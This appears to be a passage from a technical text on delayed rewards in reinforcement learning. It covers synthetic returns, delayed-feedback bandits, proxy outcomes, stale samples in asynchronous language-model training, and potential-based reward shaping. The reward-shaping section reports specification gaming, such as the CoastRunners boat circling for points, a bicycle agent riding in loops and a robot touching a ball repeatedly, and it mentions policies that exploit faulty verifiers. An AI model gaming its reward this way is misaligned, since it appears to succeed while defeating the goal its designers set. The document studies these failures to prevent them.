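Here b is the part of the reward that the current state explains, and c is the contribution of each earlier state. The gate g, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier contributions matter at this step. Once the network has learned c, the agent receives a state's c as an extra reward, called the synthetic return, as soon as it enters that state, so no estimate has to pass through the steps between that state and the real reward.

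In the Key-to-Door task, the agent first has 15 steps in which it can pick up a key, but gets no reward for doing so. It then collects apples for 60 steps, earning 1 point each, and finally earns 5 points at a door if it has the key. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but did not consistently pick up the key. An agent with synthetic returns learned to do both, and the extra reward from synthetic returns rose sharply when it picked up the key. In a version of Catch with 20 balls and all points given at the end, the agent with synthetic returns learned to catch every ball within 60 million steps. The standard agent caught an average of 13 balls after 200 million steps.

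The most striking result came from the Atari game Skiing, which penalizes the player for missed gates only at the end. The agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the previous record holder, Agent57, needed 43.5 billion in its best run. Raposo and colleagues report a 25-fold improvement, but this compares the best runs, and they say that results varied substantially between runs and with the training settings.

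Pignatelli and colleagues describe the method as stable only in a narrow range of settings. They also write that it assumes a single action deserves the credit, but Catch is a counterexample, since up to 20 catches share one reward. Raposo and colleagues instead state the restriction that earlier states contribute to only one later moment. If two earlier states predict a reward equally well, the method has no rule for choosing between them, so it can credit a state that merely accompanies the real cause.

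Pignatelli and colleagues find that methods that divide up the return, including RUDDER and synthetic returns, consistently outperform TD learning in published experiments, but that no theory guarantees this improvement. None of these methods became a standard part of language-model training. Lambert's account of language-model training focuses on REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. Of these, only PPO learns a value for each token. Assigning credit to individual steps in a language model's answer has since become its own research area.

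### Whether long horizons are inherently harder

The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that even in small problems, the number of episodes needed to find a good policy must grow at least as fast as some power of H. Ruosong Wang, Simon Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) by showing that the number can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of H. The logarithm doubles when H increases from a thousand to a million.

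In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2021), Zhang, Ji and Du gave a sharper result. For S states, A actions and K episodes, their algorithm's total loss of reward compared with the best policy is at most about

√(SAK) + S²A

multiplied by logarithmic factors, which are the only place where H appears. The first term is also the best possible order for a bandit problem with S situations, in which every episode lasts one step.

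These results assume that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, however long the episode is, so the variance of the return is at most 1/4. For a fixed policy, that variance is the sum of what each step adds, so in an episode of 1,000 steps, most steps can add very little. A long episode also visits the same few states repeatedly, and the agent learns more about how the environment works from each visit.

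A second assumption is that the environment follows the same rules at every step. If the rules can differ between steps, the agent must learn them separately for each one, and the number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to H. The results also apply to tabular problems, where the agent can store an estimate for every state, and to algorithms that explore systematically.

The ten-switch lock satisfies the limit on reward, but its number of states roughly doubles with each added switch. An agent choosing the next switch can be in 1,023 states on a lock with ten switches and in more than a million on one with twenty. A bound that depends on the number of states can therefore grow exponentially with the number of switches. Language models are even further from the tabular case, because the same long text rarely occurs twice and they have to generalise between texts.

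The difficulty also depends on the learning method. The row of ten doors has only a few states, yet a random policy takes far longer to get through it than a learner that explores one door at a time. Adding dummy switches to the lock keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but adds noise that an ordinary policy gradient must average out.

The length of an episode is also different from the delay. Pignatelli and colleagues separate two causes of delay. An action may pay off only if the agent does other things correctly afterwards, as with the key and the door, or the result may be settled early but arrive late. In the second case, the agent has nothing more to get right, so the main difficulty is ignoring what happens between the action and the reward. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure how delayed the effects in a task are.

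Finally, the theory counts only the number of episodes, regardless of their length. If a task with a million steps per episode needs only twice as many episodes as one with a thousand, the agent still has to take 2,000 times as many steps.

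## Learning when feedback arrives after the learner has moved on

Feedback can also arrive after the learner has begun other episodes. A doctor who gives a cancer patient one of two treatments has made a single decision, so it is clear which action to credit. But the result may take years, and other patients need treatment in the meantime. A streaming service has the same problem if it judges a recommendation by whether the listener still returns two months later.

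How much a delay hurts learning depends on how many decisions the learner makes while it waits. During a two-month delay, a clinical trial that enrols one patient a month makes two decisions, while a website that makes a million recommendations a day makes about 60 million. Some trials assign more new patients to the treatment that has done better so far. According to *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure*, assuming immediate results in these trials may be reasonable in emergency medicine, where results come quickly, or for rare diseases, where patients enrol slowly, but it is unrealistic for many cancer trials.

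Suppose the ten-switch lock reports each result 100 episodes late. If the agent receives only a final mark, the delay hardly matters, because the agent can avoid repeating combinations without knowing their results. It still reaches the right one after 512.5 episodes on average and finds out 100 episodes later.

Delay slows learning more when each result should guide the next choice. If the lock reports the position of the first wrong switch, an agent that waits for each result before trying anything new reaches the right combination at about episode 501 on average, instead of episode 6 without the delay. A faster agent spends the first 64 episodes trying every setting of the first six switches. One of these attempts has all six right, so its result also reveals the seventh. All 64 results have arrived by episode 164, leaving at most eight combinations, so the agent opens the lock by episode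 171.

### How much delay adds to regret

Most of the theory concerns bandit problems, in which each episode is a single decision. It measures the cost of learning by regret, the expected reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best action every time:

R = Tμ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best action, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the action chosen in round t.

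For example, one treatment might work 60% of the time and another 50%, with each result arriving 100 rounds late. The learner makes its first 100 choices before seeing any results. If it chooses at random, it gives the worse treatment about 50 times and loses 0.1 expected successes each time, for a regret of about 5. From then on, one result arrives every round, just as it would without the delay. Choosing at random for 10,000 rounds would give a regret of about 500.

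Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that the extra cost stays this small in the random setting, where each action's rewards always come from the same distribution. Their method keeps a queue of results for each action and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the queues. When that algorithm chooses an action, it takes the next result from the action's queue. If the queue is empty, the program keeps taking the action in the real world until a result arrives. The ordinary algorithm therefore never experiences a delay. This works because any result of an action is as informative as any other. The bound is

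regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the difference in average reward between the best action and action i, and Gᵢ is the expected largest number of results for action i outstanding at once. With the two treatments, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 100 = 10, whether the learner makes a thousand choices or a million.

The bound can grow with the number of actions because it adds up the outstanding results of every action. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) explains that later work removed this dependence. With 50 actions and an average delay of 100 rounds, the added regret falls from the order of 5,000 to the order of 100.

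In the adversarial setting, rewards can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has designed. Regret then compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. The queues no longer work, because an action that paid well on Monday may pay nothing on Friday. For a delay of d rounds, Joulani and colleagues instead run d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so each copy has its last result before its next turn. If one algorithm's regret over n rounds is about √n, the copies together have a regret of

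(d + 1) × √(n/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)n)

A delay of 100 rounds therefore multiplies the regret by about 10. Joulani and colleagues concluded that delay adds to regret in the random setting and multiplies it in the adversarial one, but they did not prove that a better bandit algorithm was impossible.

A better one does exist. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) reduced the regret for K actions from the order of √((d + 1)KT) to √((K + d)T), and showed that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 actions, a delay of 100 rounds then raises regret by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 10. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, obtained a bound in which delay appears as a separate term:

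√(KT) + √(D log K)

D is the sum of all the delays. So even in the adversarial setting, delay adds a term to the regret. The added regret stops growing in the random setting, but in the adversarial setting a constant delay makes D, and therefore the added regret, grow with every round.

A few extreme delays add less regret than the total delay D implies, because the algorithm can leave out some rounds, each of which then adds at most 1 to the regret. For example, if there are two actions and ten results each take 5,000 rounds while the rest arrive at once, leaving out those ten adds about 10 to the regret. Including them would add about 190, ignoring constant factors.

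### When good results take longer

Delays are more misleading when they depend on the result. Suppose 10% of the people who see advert A buy the product, all within a day, while 15% of those who see advert B buy it, spread evenly over 30 days. Three days after the company shows both adverts, 10% of A's viewers and 1.5% of B's have bought the product. A learner that counts everyone else as a failure will choose the worse advert. It can avoid the mistake by counting only people who saw the advert at least 30 days ago, but then it can't use recent data.

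Schlisselberg and colleagues show that delay that depends on the result also makes it harder to generalise. If the learner estimates each action separately, the added regret is at most on the order of the longest average delay of any action. If it describes actions by n shared features, so that one result informs its estimates for many actions, the unavoidable addition is about √n times larger, or 10 times larger with 100 features. This √n factor does not arise when the delay is unrelated to the result.

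### Late rewards without labels

A shop may see only its total sales for the day, without knowing which of last month's adverts produced them. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a setting where each action's reward arrives after a random delay and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round.

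If the learner alternates between two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the delays vary widely, the total reward arriving in each round averages about 0.55 whichever action the learner has just taken. But if it takes the better action 1,000 times in a row and the average delay is 10 rounds, only about ten of the rewards arriving in that stretch come from the previous action, so the average total is 0.599, close to the better action's true average of 0.6.

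Pike-Burke and colleagues built their algorithm on such stretches:

1. Take each remaining action many times in a row and average the totals that arrive.
2. Drop any action whose average is clearly below the best.
3. Take one of the remaining actions for a while and discard the totals, so that late rewards from this phase don't distort the next.
4. Repeat with longer stretches and a stricter comparison.

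The algorithm must be given the average delay or an upper limit on it. If it is also given a limit on the longest delay, and that limit is not too large, its worst-case regret is of the same order as Joulani and colleagues' bound for labelled rewards, so the missing labels add very little regret. However, the learner must be able to choose when to take each action. Pike-Burke and colleagues call the problem hopeless for a learner that can only observe, unless it has further information about where the rewards came from.

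### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Even a small regret bound can allow a long period of choices made without feedback. Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) defined the reward as the number of days on which a listener returned to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. Waiting for the full reward would leave the system without feedback for two months, while judging a show only by whether listeners returned the next day would ignore most of the outcome.

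The method predicts the full reward from the days observed so far. It records each listener's activity as a list of 59 zeros and ones. It learns from established shows what the average list is, how much shows differ, how much listeners to the same show differ, and how activity on one day relates to activity on later days. It then updates its estimate for a new show every day using Bayes' rule.

A simplified version uses only the first week. Suppose listeners to past shows returned on an average of 1 day in the first week and 3.5 days overall, and each extra day in a show's first-week average was associated with 3 more days overall. A new show averages 1.4 days in its first week. If this figure comes from thousands of listeners, the predicted total is about 3.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.7 days. If it comes from so few listeners that chance accounts for half of the variation in first-week averages, the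 prediction rises only half as much above 3.5, to 4.1 days.

The program chooses among shows using Thompson sampling. It draws a value for each show from the current probability distribution for that show and recommends the show with the highest draw. Draws for a show with little data vary widely, so the program still recommends it sometimes.

In Spotify's data, eight days of activity from a very large number of listeners would explain half of the variation between shows, and a month would explain 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of recommendations from 200 shows. The program that waited for full rewards did poorly for the first 60 days. The one that used next-day returns did well for about a month, then settled on a few inferior shows. The predictive method performed almost as well as a program that received every full reward immediately.

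In *Impatient Bandits*, a later paper on the same method, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) found that most of this advantage came from the data on past shows. When they replaced what the program had learned from those shows with an uninformative starting belief, it did about as badly as the program that waited. In another simulation, a new show replaced the oldest of 60 every day, so each show disappeared at about the time its first full rewards arrived. The predictive method then had less than half the regret of either alternative.

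Spotify also tested the predictions on real users for two months. The existing system learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, the new system produced over 50% more days of listening per recommendation shown. Across all shows on that part of the home page, the increase was 7%, while first listens fell slightly. The new system did not deliberately explore, so the result supports the predictions rather than the complete bandit algorithm.

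### When the proxy and the outcome part company

An early sign used in place of a later outcome is called a proxy or surrogate. It can improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes a trial, begun in 1987, of drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths compared with a placebo. Doctors had expected such drugs to save lives because heart attack patients who often have extra beats are at greater risk. A learner rewarded for suppressing the beats would have kept prescribing encainide and flecainide.

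The paradox can also arise when a change affects people differently. Suppose a streaming service has 900 loyal subscribers and 100 who are thinking of leaving. A new design makes the loyal subscribers watch 10 minutes more a day and the others 5 minutes less, and ten of those others cancel. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes a day, but the service loses subscribers. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes this pattern and a more common problem. People with more free time both watch more and stay subscribed longer, so past data overstate how much extra viewing would help keep subscribers.

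Such reversals seem to be rare on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of specialists from 15 platforms. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But two months may be too short to reveal a reversal. Facebook removed some quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active.

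Experiments on human-designed changes may also understate the risk that a learner optimising the proxy will harm the outcome. If one change in 20 improves the proxy but harms the outcome, people running ordinary experiments will rarely test such a change, but a learner that searches thousands of options for the highest proxy score may choose one every time. The same problem occurs when a policy learns to exploit a faulty verifier.

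Spotify's method offers partial protection because later evidence replaces the early prediction. If a new kind of show attracts many listeners in the first week and then loses them all, the estimate falls as the days pass. A method that uses only second-day data would miss that decline. Neither method protects against a mismatch between 60 days of listening and what the company or its listeners want in the longer run. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for choosing or checking proxies.

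### Training on answers from an older model

A similar problem can arise within a single training run of a language model. Some answers take much longer to generate than others, so if the program waits for the slowest one before each update, many processors sit idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting some machines keep generating answers while others update the model. By the time an answer reaches the trainer, the model has changed, so the reward is still correct for that answer, but the answer came from an earlier policy. An answer's staleness is the number of updates made since the model version that generated it.

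Importance weighting corrects for the change. If the old policy μ wrote answer y and the current policy is π, the program multiplies the answer's contribution by

w(y) = π(y)/μ(y)

An old answer counts double if the current policy would give it twice as often as the old policy did. This weighting makes the average over old answers equal the average over new ones. Suppose the old policy set each of the lock's ten switches by coin toss, and the current policy sets each one correctly with probability 0.9. A success then has a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or 357. On average, 1,024 old episodes contain one success, so the weighted average is 357/1,024, or 35%, which is the current policy's true pass rate.

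The average is right, but it depends almost entirely on whether that one success occurred. By a standard measure, 1,000 of these weighted episodes are equivalent to only about seven fresh ones. Long answers make the problem worse because the weight is a product over tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. According to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), such weights make gradient estimates noisier, and a few answers can dominate an update.

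GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token and clips its effect, instead of multiplying the ratios together. This reduces noise but introduces an error, because it ignores how likely the current policy was to write the preceding text. A fixed clipping limit also works poorly on stale data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) explains that a tight limit slows learning on most tokens, while a loose one lets the stalest tokens move the policy too far. Its method tightens the limit only for very stale tokens. The ratios can differ from 1 even when the data is fresh, because the generating and training software may round numbers differently.

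Other methods control the size of the update. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), M2PO limits the average squared weight, and VCPO adapts the learning rate to the number of fresh answers that the weighted answers are equivalent to. A value function needs its own correction because it learns from the old policy's returns. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies importance weights to a limited number of tokens and uses the actual final result beyond that point, so the reward still reaches early tokens without a long product of ratios.

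Published systems differ greatly in how much staleness they accept. *DORA* (2026) describes a training system that accepts answers up to three updates old, and reports almost no loss of quality. Fresh answers passed 58.9% of the time and answers one update old passed 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update occurs. The delay therefore depends on the result, as with the slow buyers of advert B, and a trainer that used whatever arrived first would train on too many easy problems.

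This comparison shows that slightly stale answers are as good as fresh ones, but it doesn't show that they are equally useful for training. Two policies with the same pass rate can give very different probabilities to the same answer, and these probabilities determine the weights.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method remained stable with answers 50 updates old and ran 2.46 times as fast per update as training that waits for every answer. The number of updates alone is a poor measure of how stale an answer is, because 50 updates with a low learning rate may change the policy less than three with a high one. The method therefore isn't necessarily 17 times as tolerant of stale answers as a system with a limit of three updates.

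## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

When success is rare or far away, a designer can add smaller rewards for progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, a term from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes how to teach a dog to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The owner can change the rewards as the dog improves, but a training program often keeps the same rewards throughout, so an agent may get more reward from the steps than from the task.

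### Rewards that an agent can collect in a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

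Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, so each lap earns 60 points. After 17 laps, the agent has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more. Riding in circles of a certain size also keeps the bicycle very stable.

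Parr describes a robot soccer player with a similar problem. In addition to the usual reward for scoring, its designers gave it a reward for getting the ball, and the robot vibrated against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. If a goal earns 100 points and a touch earns 1, a robot that touches the ball twice a second earns more than a goal is worth in under a minute. A smaller reward for touching would only delay this, unless the episode ended first.

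OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progressing around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

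*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. This reading is slightly generous, because OpenAI used the game's own score as the whole reward and assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Nobody had written down a separate reward for finishing, so the training program had no original goal to preserve.

In all three cases, the agent could return to where it had been with a net gain in reward. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a small numerical example. Each step earns −1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point in total, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating them and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts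 3 points for every step back, the two steps total −2 points, as they did before shaping.

### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. For every move from s to a next state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

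F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ works like height on a map. Climbing earns a reward, and going back down takes away the same amount. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added rewards exactly when it is optimal without them, for any choice of Φ, provided that the designer handles the end of each episode correctly.

The proof only requires adding up the rewards of one episode. Let the episode visit states s₀ to s_N, and let U be its return without shaping. With shaping, the return is

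U′ = U + Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)), for t from 0 to N − 1

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. Entering state s₃, for example, adds γ³Φ(s₃), and leaving it subtracts γ³Φ(s₃). These terms cancel, which leaves

U′ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaped return is U − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions do not affect its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and cannot change their ranking.

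The same sum works from any state along the way. For every policy, good or bad,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

As Klassen notes, shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. If a policy's value is 0.1 below the best policy's without shaping, the gap is still 0.1 with shaping. The advantage Q − V does not change either, because Φ(s) cancels when V is subtracted from Q.

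Parr remarks that designers sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. This can bring the problem back. Suppose γ is 0.99, one state has a potential of 1, and all others have 0. The agent is next to that state, and the task's reward of 1 is 100 steps away, so its discounted value is 0.37. Without the discount factor in the added reward, the agent earns 1 for entering the state and loses nothing by staying there forever, so it never sets out for the goal. With the discount factor, it earns 0.99 for entering and loses 0.01 for every step it stays. The discounted losses add up to 0.99, so it gains nothing by staying there forever.

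### The end of the episode

The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best unless it is the same for every episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, an agent with γ = 0.9 receives 900 for entering the first and 109 for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the worse one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the rewards of 0 and 100.

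Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward for the last move only. He later rejected it because the designer could have given the same misleading potentials to the states just before the end.

The condition also applies when the program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, although the correct reward can then look absurd. Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from its goal, its potential is minus the distance to the goal, and rewards are undiscounted. An agent that gets to within 400 metres before time runs out has earned 600 points, and it earns another 400 on its last step, when the potential rises from about −400 to 0. An agent that never leaves the start earns nothing until the last step and then receives 1,000. Both receive a shaping total of 1,000, as the theorem requires. Neither reached the goal, so their rewards in the original task are also equal.

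If the designer leaves out the final deduction, the first agent receives a higher total reward. The designer may reasonably want this, but it changes the task by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal even if it never reaches it.

### Whether other shaping rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not differences of potentials. Their theorem also has a partial converse. According to Parr's slides, any shaping reward that cannot be written as a difference of potentials changes the best policy in at least one environment.

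Without discounting, a shaping reward can change the best behaviour in some environments if its total around a loop of states isn't zero. Suppose the total is positive. If the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely and the task gives only a modest reward for leaving, the agent will stay in the loop. A negative total causes trouble when the task is to go round the loop, as for a robot on patrol. If the task reward for each round is smaller than the amount the shaping reward subtracts, the robot will stay where it is.

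The only remaining possibility is that the added rewards around every loop sum to zero. Any two routes from one state to another must then have the same total, because the same return route completes a loop with either one. If we pick a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total on any route from there to s, the added reward for each transition is the difference between the potentials of its two states. This argument requires a way back from every state. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the original converse also relied on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and Jenner and colleagues weakened that assumption in 2022.

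The converse concerns safety in every environment, but a designer usually has only one. On the ten-switch lock, the agent sets each switch once and cannot go back, so there is no loop to exploit. An extra 0.05 for each right switch, never deducted later, would leave the right combination as the best choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task. A designer has to know how the environment works to use such a result, but not to use the potential rule.

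### The lock with a potential

Let the potential of the ten-switch lock be the fraction of its switches that are already correct. It starts at 0, rises by 0.1 with each correct switch, stays the same after a wrong one, and returns to 0 at the end of the episode. There is no discounting.

| Episode | Rewards for switches 1 to 9 | Reward for switch 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 |
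| Only switch 10 wrong | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Only switch 4 wrong | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Five of the first nine right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The total reward for each episode is the same as on the original lock, and only the timing has changed. The agent receives exactly 0.1 for each switch in a successful episode, but if it fails, it loses all the reward it received along the way.

After one episode, a learner that remembers its rewards can work out the correct settings of the first nine switches from the timing alone. The tenth usually remains unknown, because the last reward cancels the potential whichever way the agent sets that switch. The learner needs about 2.5 episodes on average to open the lock, compared with 512.5 when it receives only the final mark. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change the goal, but the information that makes shaping useful comes from the designer, who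 must know the code to compute the potential.

### Which learning methods benefit

A method that scores whole episodes doesn't benefit from the intermediate rewards that potential-based shaping adds. Shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, and GRPO removes that change when it subtracts the group's mean. On the shaped lock, nearly all groups of eight random attempts therefore still produce no gradient.

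If the designer leaves out the final shaping reward, the totals change. An attempt with seven right switches then scores 0.7 and one with four scores 0.4, so GRPO can learn from nearly every group. Intermediate rewards help GRPO only when they change the differences between totals, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies. The designer must therefore check that a policy cannot score higher by collecting partial rewards than by completing the task. The lock passes this check because the right combination scores 2 and any other scores at most 0.9.

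Policy gradient methods that credit each action with the rewards that follow it, known as the reward-to-go, might seem better placed. But the sum that proved the theorem also gives the shaped reward-to-go:

G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

REINFORCE computes the same thing when it uses Φ as a baseline. Like any baseline, Φ can change only how noisy the gradient estimates are. On the lock, a right first switch earns 0.1 immediately, but in a failed episode the last step subtracts that 0.1, so the first switch has a reward-to-go of 0 whether it was right or wrong. If three of the first four switches are right and the lock stays shut, the fifth switch has a reward-to-go of −0.3, again whether it was right or wrong.

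This potential is a poor baseline for a random policy because the true value of nearly every state is close to 0, while the potential before the tenth switch averages 0.45. On the original lock without a baseline, a failed episode does not change the policy, but with shaping it makes most of the agent's choices slightly less likely, whether right or wrong, which only adds noise.

Shaping helps methods that update before the full return is known, such as one-step temporal-difference (TD) learning. If all value estimates start at 0, a correct first switch gives a TD error of 0.1 and a wrong one gives 0. A program that uses these errors as advantages can improve the policy before the lock has ever opened.

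This help may not last. If the policy stays random for long, the value estimates come to include the final loss, and the TD error for a correct first switch shrinks to its true advantage of 1/1,024. The policy has to improve before the value estimates become accurate, because after that shaping no longer affects the advantages, whichever λ the program uses.

The effect is strongest when the potential equals V\*, the value function of the best policy. After shaping, the best expected return from every state is 0, and any action worse than the best has a negative expected return. The agent can therefore find the best action by comparing only the average shaped reward that each action earns on the next step. Parr points out that value iteration, which computes values from a known model of the environment, would then finish after one round if all its values started at zero.

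A potential can be useful for the information it gives about the task as well as for its closeness to V\*. On the lock, V\* is 1 as long as every switch so far is right, and 0 after the first mistake. Using V\* as the potential gives a reward of −1 for the first wrong switch and 0 for every other switch. The agent therefore learns the position of its first mistake, which is enough to open the lock in six episodes on average. The share of right switches is a less accurate estimate of the value, but it also reveals which switches are right after the first mistake, so a learner with perfect memory can open the lock in 2.5 episodes on average.

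### A potential as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explains why the benefit comes early in training. He compares two agents that use Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates Q(s, a). The first agent starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their estimates.

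To see why, suppose the second agent's estimates are still higher than the first's by exactly Φ. After a move from s to s′ with ordinary reward r, the first agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's formula has no shaping terms, but its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so its error contains the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Both agents therefore make the same correction, and the gap between their estimates stays at Φ. Because this gap is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing the actions' estimates gives both agents the same probabilities. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate and the two most common ways of adding random exploration.

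The result extends to other TD methods, including those with eligibility traces. For problems whose states can be listed in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates to Φ and leaving the rewards unchanged. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous and the agent cannot represent each one separately, because the designer can choose any function of the state as a potential.

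If a starting guess is wrong, the agent has to unlearn it. The best policy stays the same, but Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration.

Starting estimates that are too low do the most harm. Wiewiora cites Koenig and Simmons (1996), who studied tasks where the agent must reach a goal. If the estimates start below the true values, the number of steps the agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high enough and the environment is deterministic, the number of steps grows only polynomially.

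High initial estimates encourage exploration because an action's estimate falls once the agent tries it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and every estimate starts at 1. Each time an action fails to reach the goal, its estimate moves down towards 0.99 or lower, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate moves on to actions it has not tried. In terms of shaping, a constant potential of 1 subtracts 0.01 from the reward at every step before the goal and 1 at the goal. Mountain Car's reward of −1 per step has a similar effect on a learner whose estimates start at 0, because the actions it has tried end up with lower estimates than those it hasn't. Novelty bonuses encourage exploration more directly.

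Grześ reports a related condition for R-MAX, which uses optimistic estimates for unvisited states. Asmuth and colleagues argued that shaping preserves this optimism if Φ(s) is at least V\*(s) in every state. But even a perfectly optimistic agent gets little help on the ten-switch lock because the lock has so many states.

### Finding a useful potential

Since V\* would be an ideal first guess, designers try to approximate it from what they know about the task. Ng and colleagues give methods based on distances and on subgoals. Klassen presents their tests in a grid where every step costs 1 and the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an attempt to approach the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average. This suggests the potential

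Φ(s) = −(number of squares to the goal)/0.8

In a ten-by-ten grid, the goal is 18 squares from the start, where the potential is −22.5. The tests also used half of this potential, which is −11.25 at the start. No route can take fewer than 18 steps, so the halved potential is certain to be optimistic at the start, while the full potential could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

In one task, the agent has to pick up four flags in order before it goes to the final square. Distance alone would mislead the agent here, so the tests used a potential that counts completed subgoals. If the agent has collected n flags and the whole task takes about t steps, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where the 0.5 allows for the agent being about halfway to the next subgoal. For a 40-step task, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag.

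In Mountain Car, a plausible potential can penalize the actions the agent needs to take. If the potential were the car's closeness to the goal, the agent would lose reward for backing up the opposite slope, which it must do to succeed. The agent could still learn the right policy, but it would first have to overcome the misleading rewards. The car's total energy, which combines its height and speed, would be a better choice because accelerating in the direction the car is already moving raises that energy, whether the car is heading towards the goal or away from it.

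A potential can also come from earlier learning. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues use the policy an agent learned on one task to shape its rewards on another. The method needs only the finished policy, so it works regardless of which algorithm produced it. Other researchers derive shaping rewards from human demonstrations.

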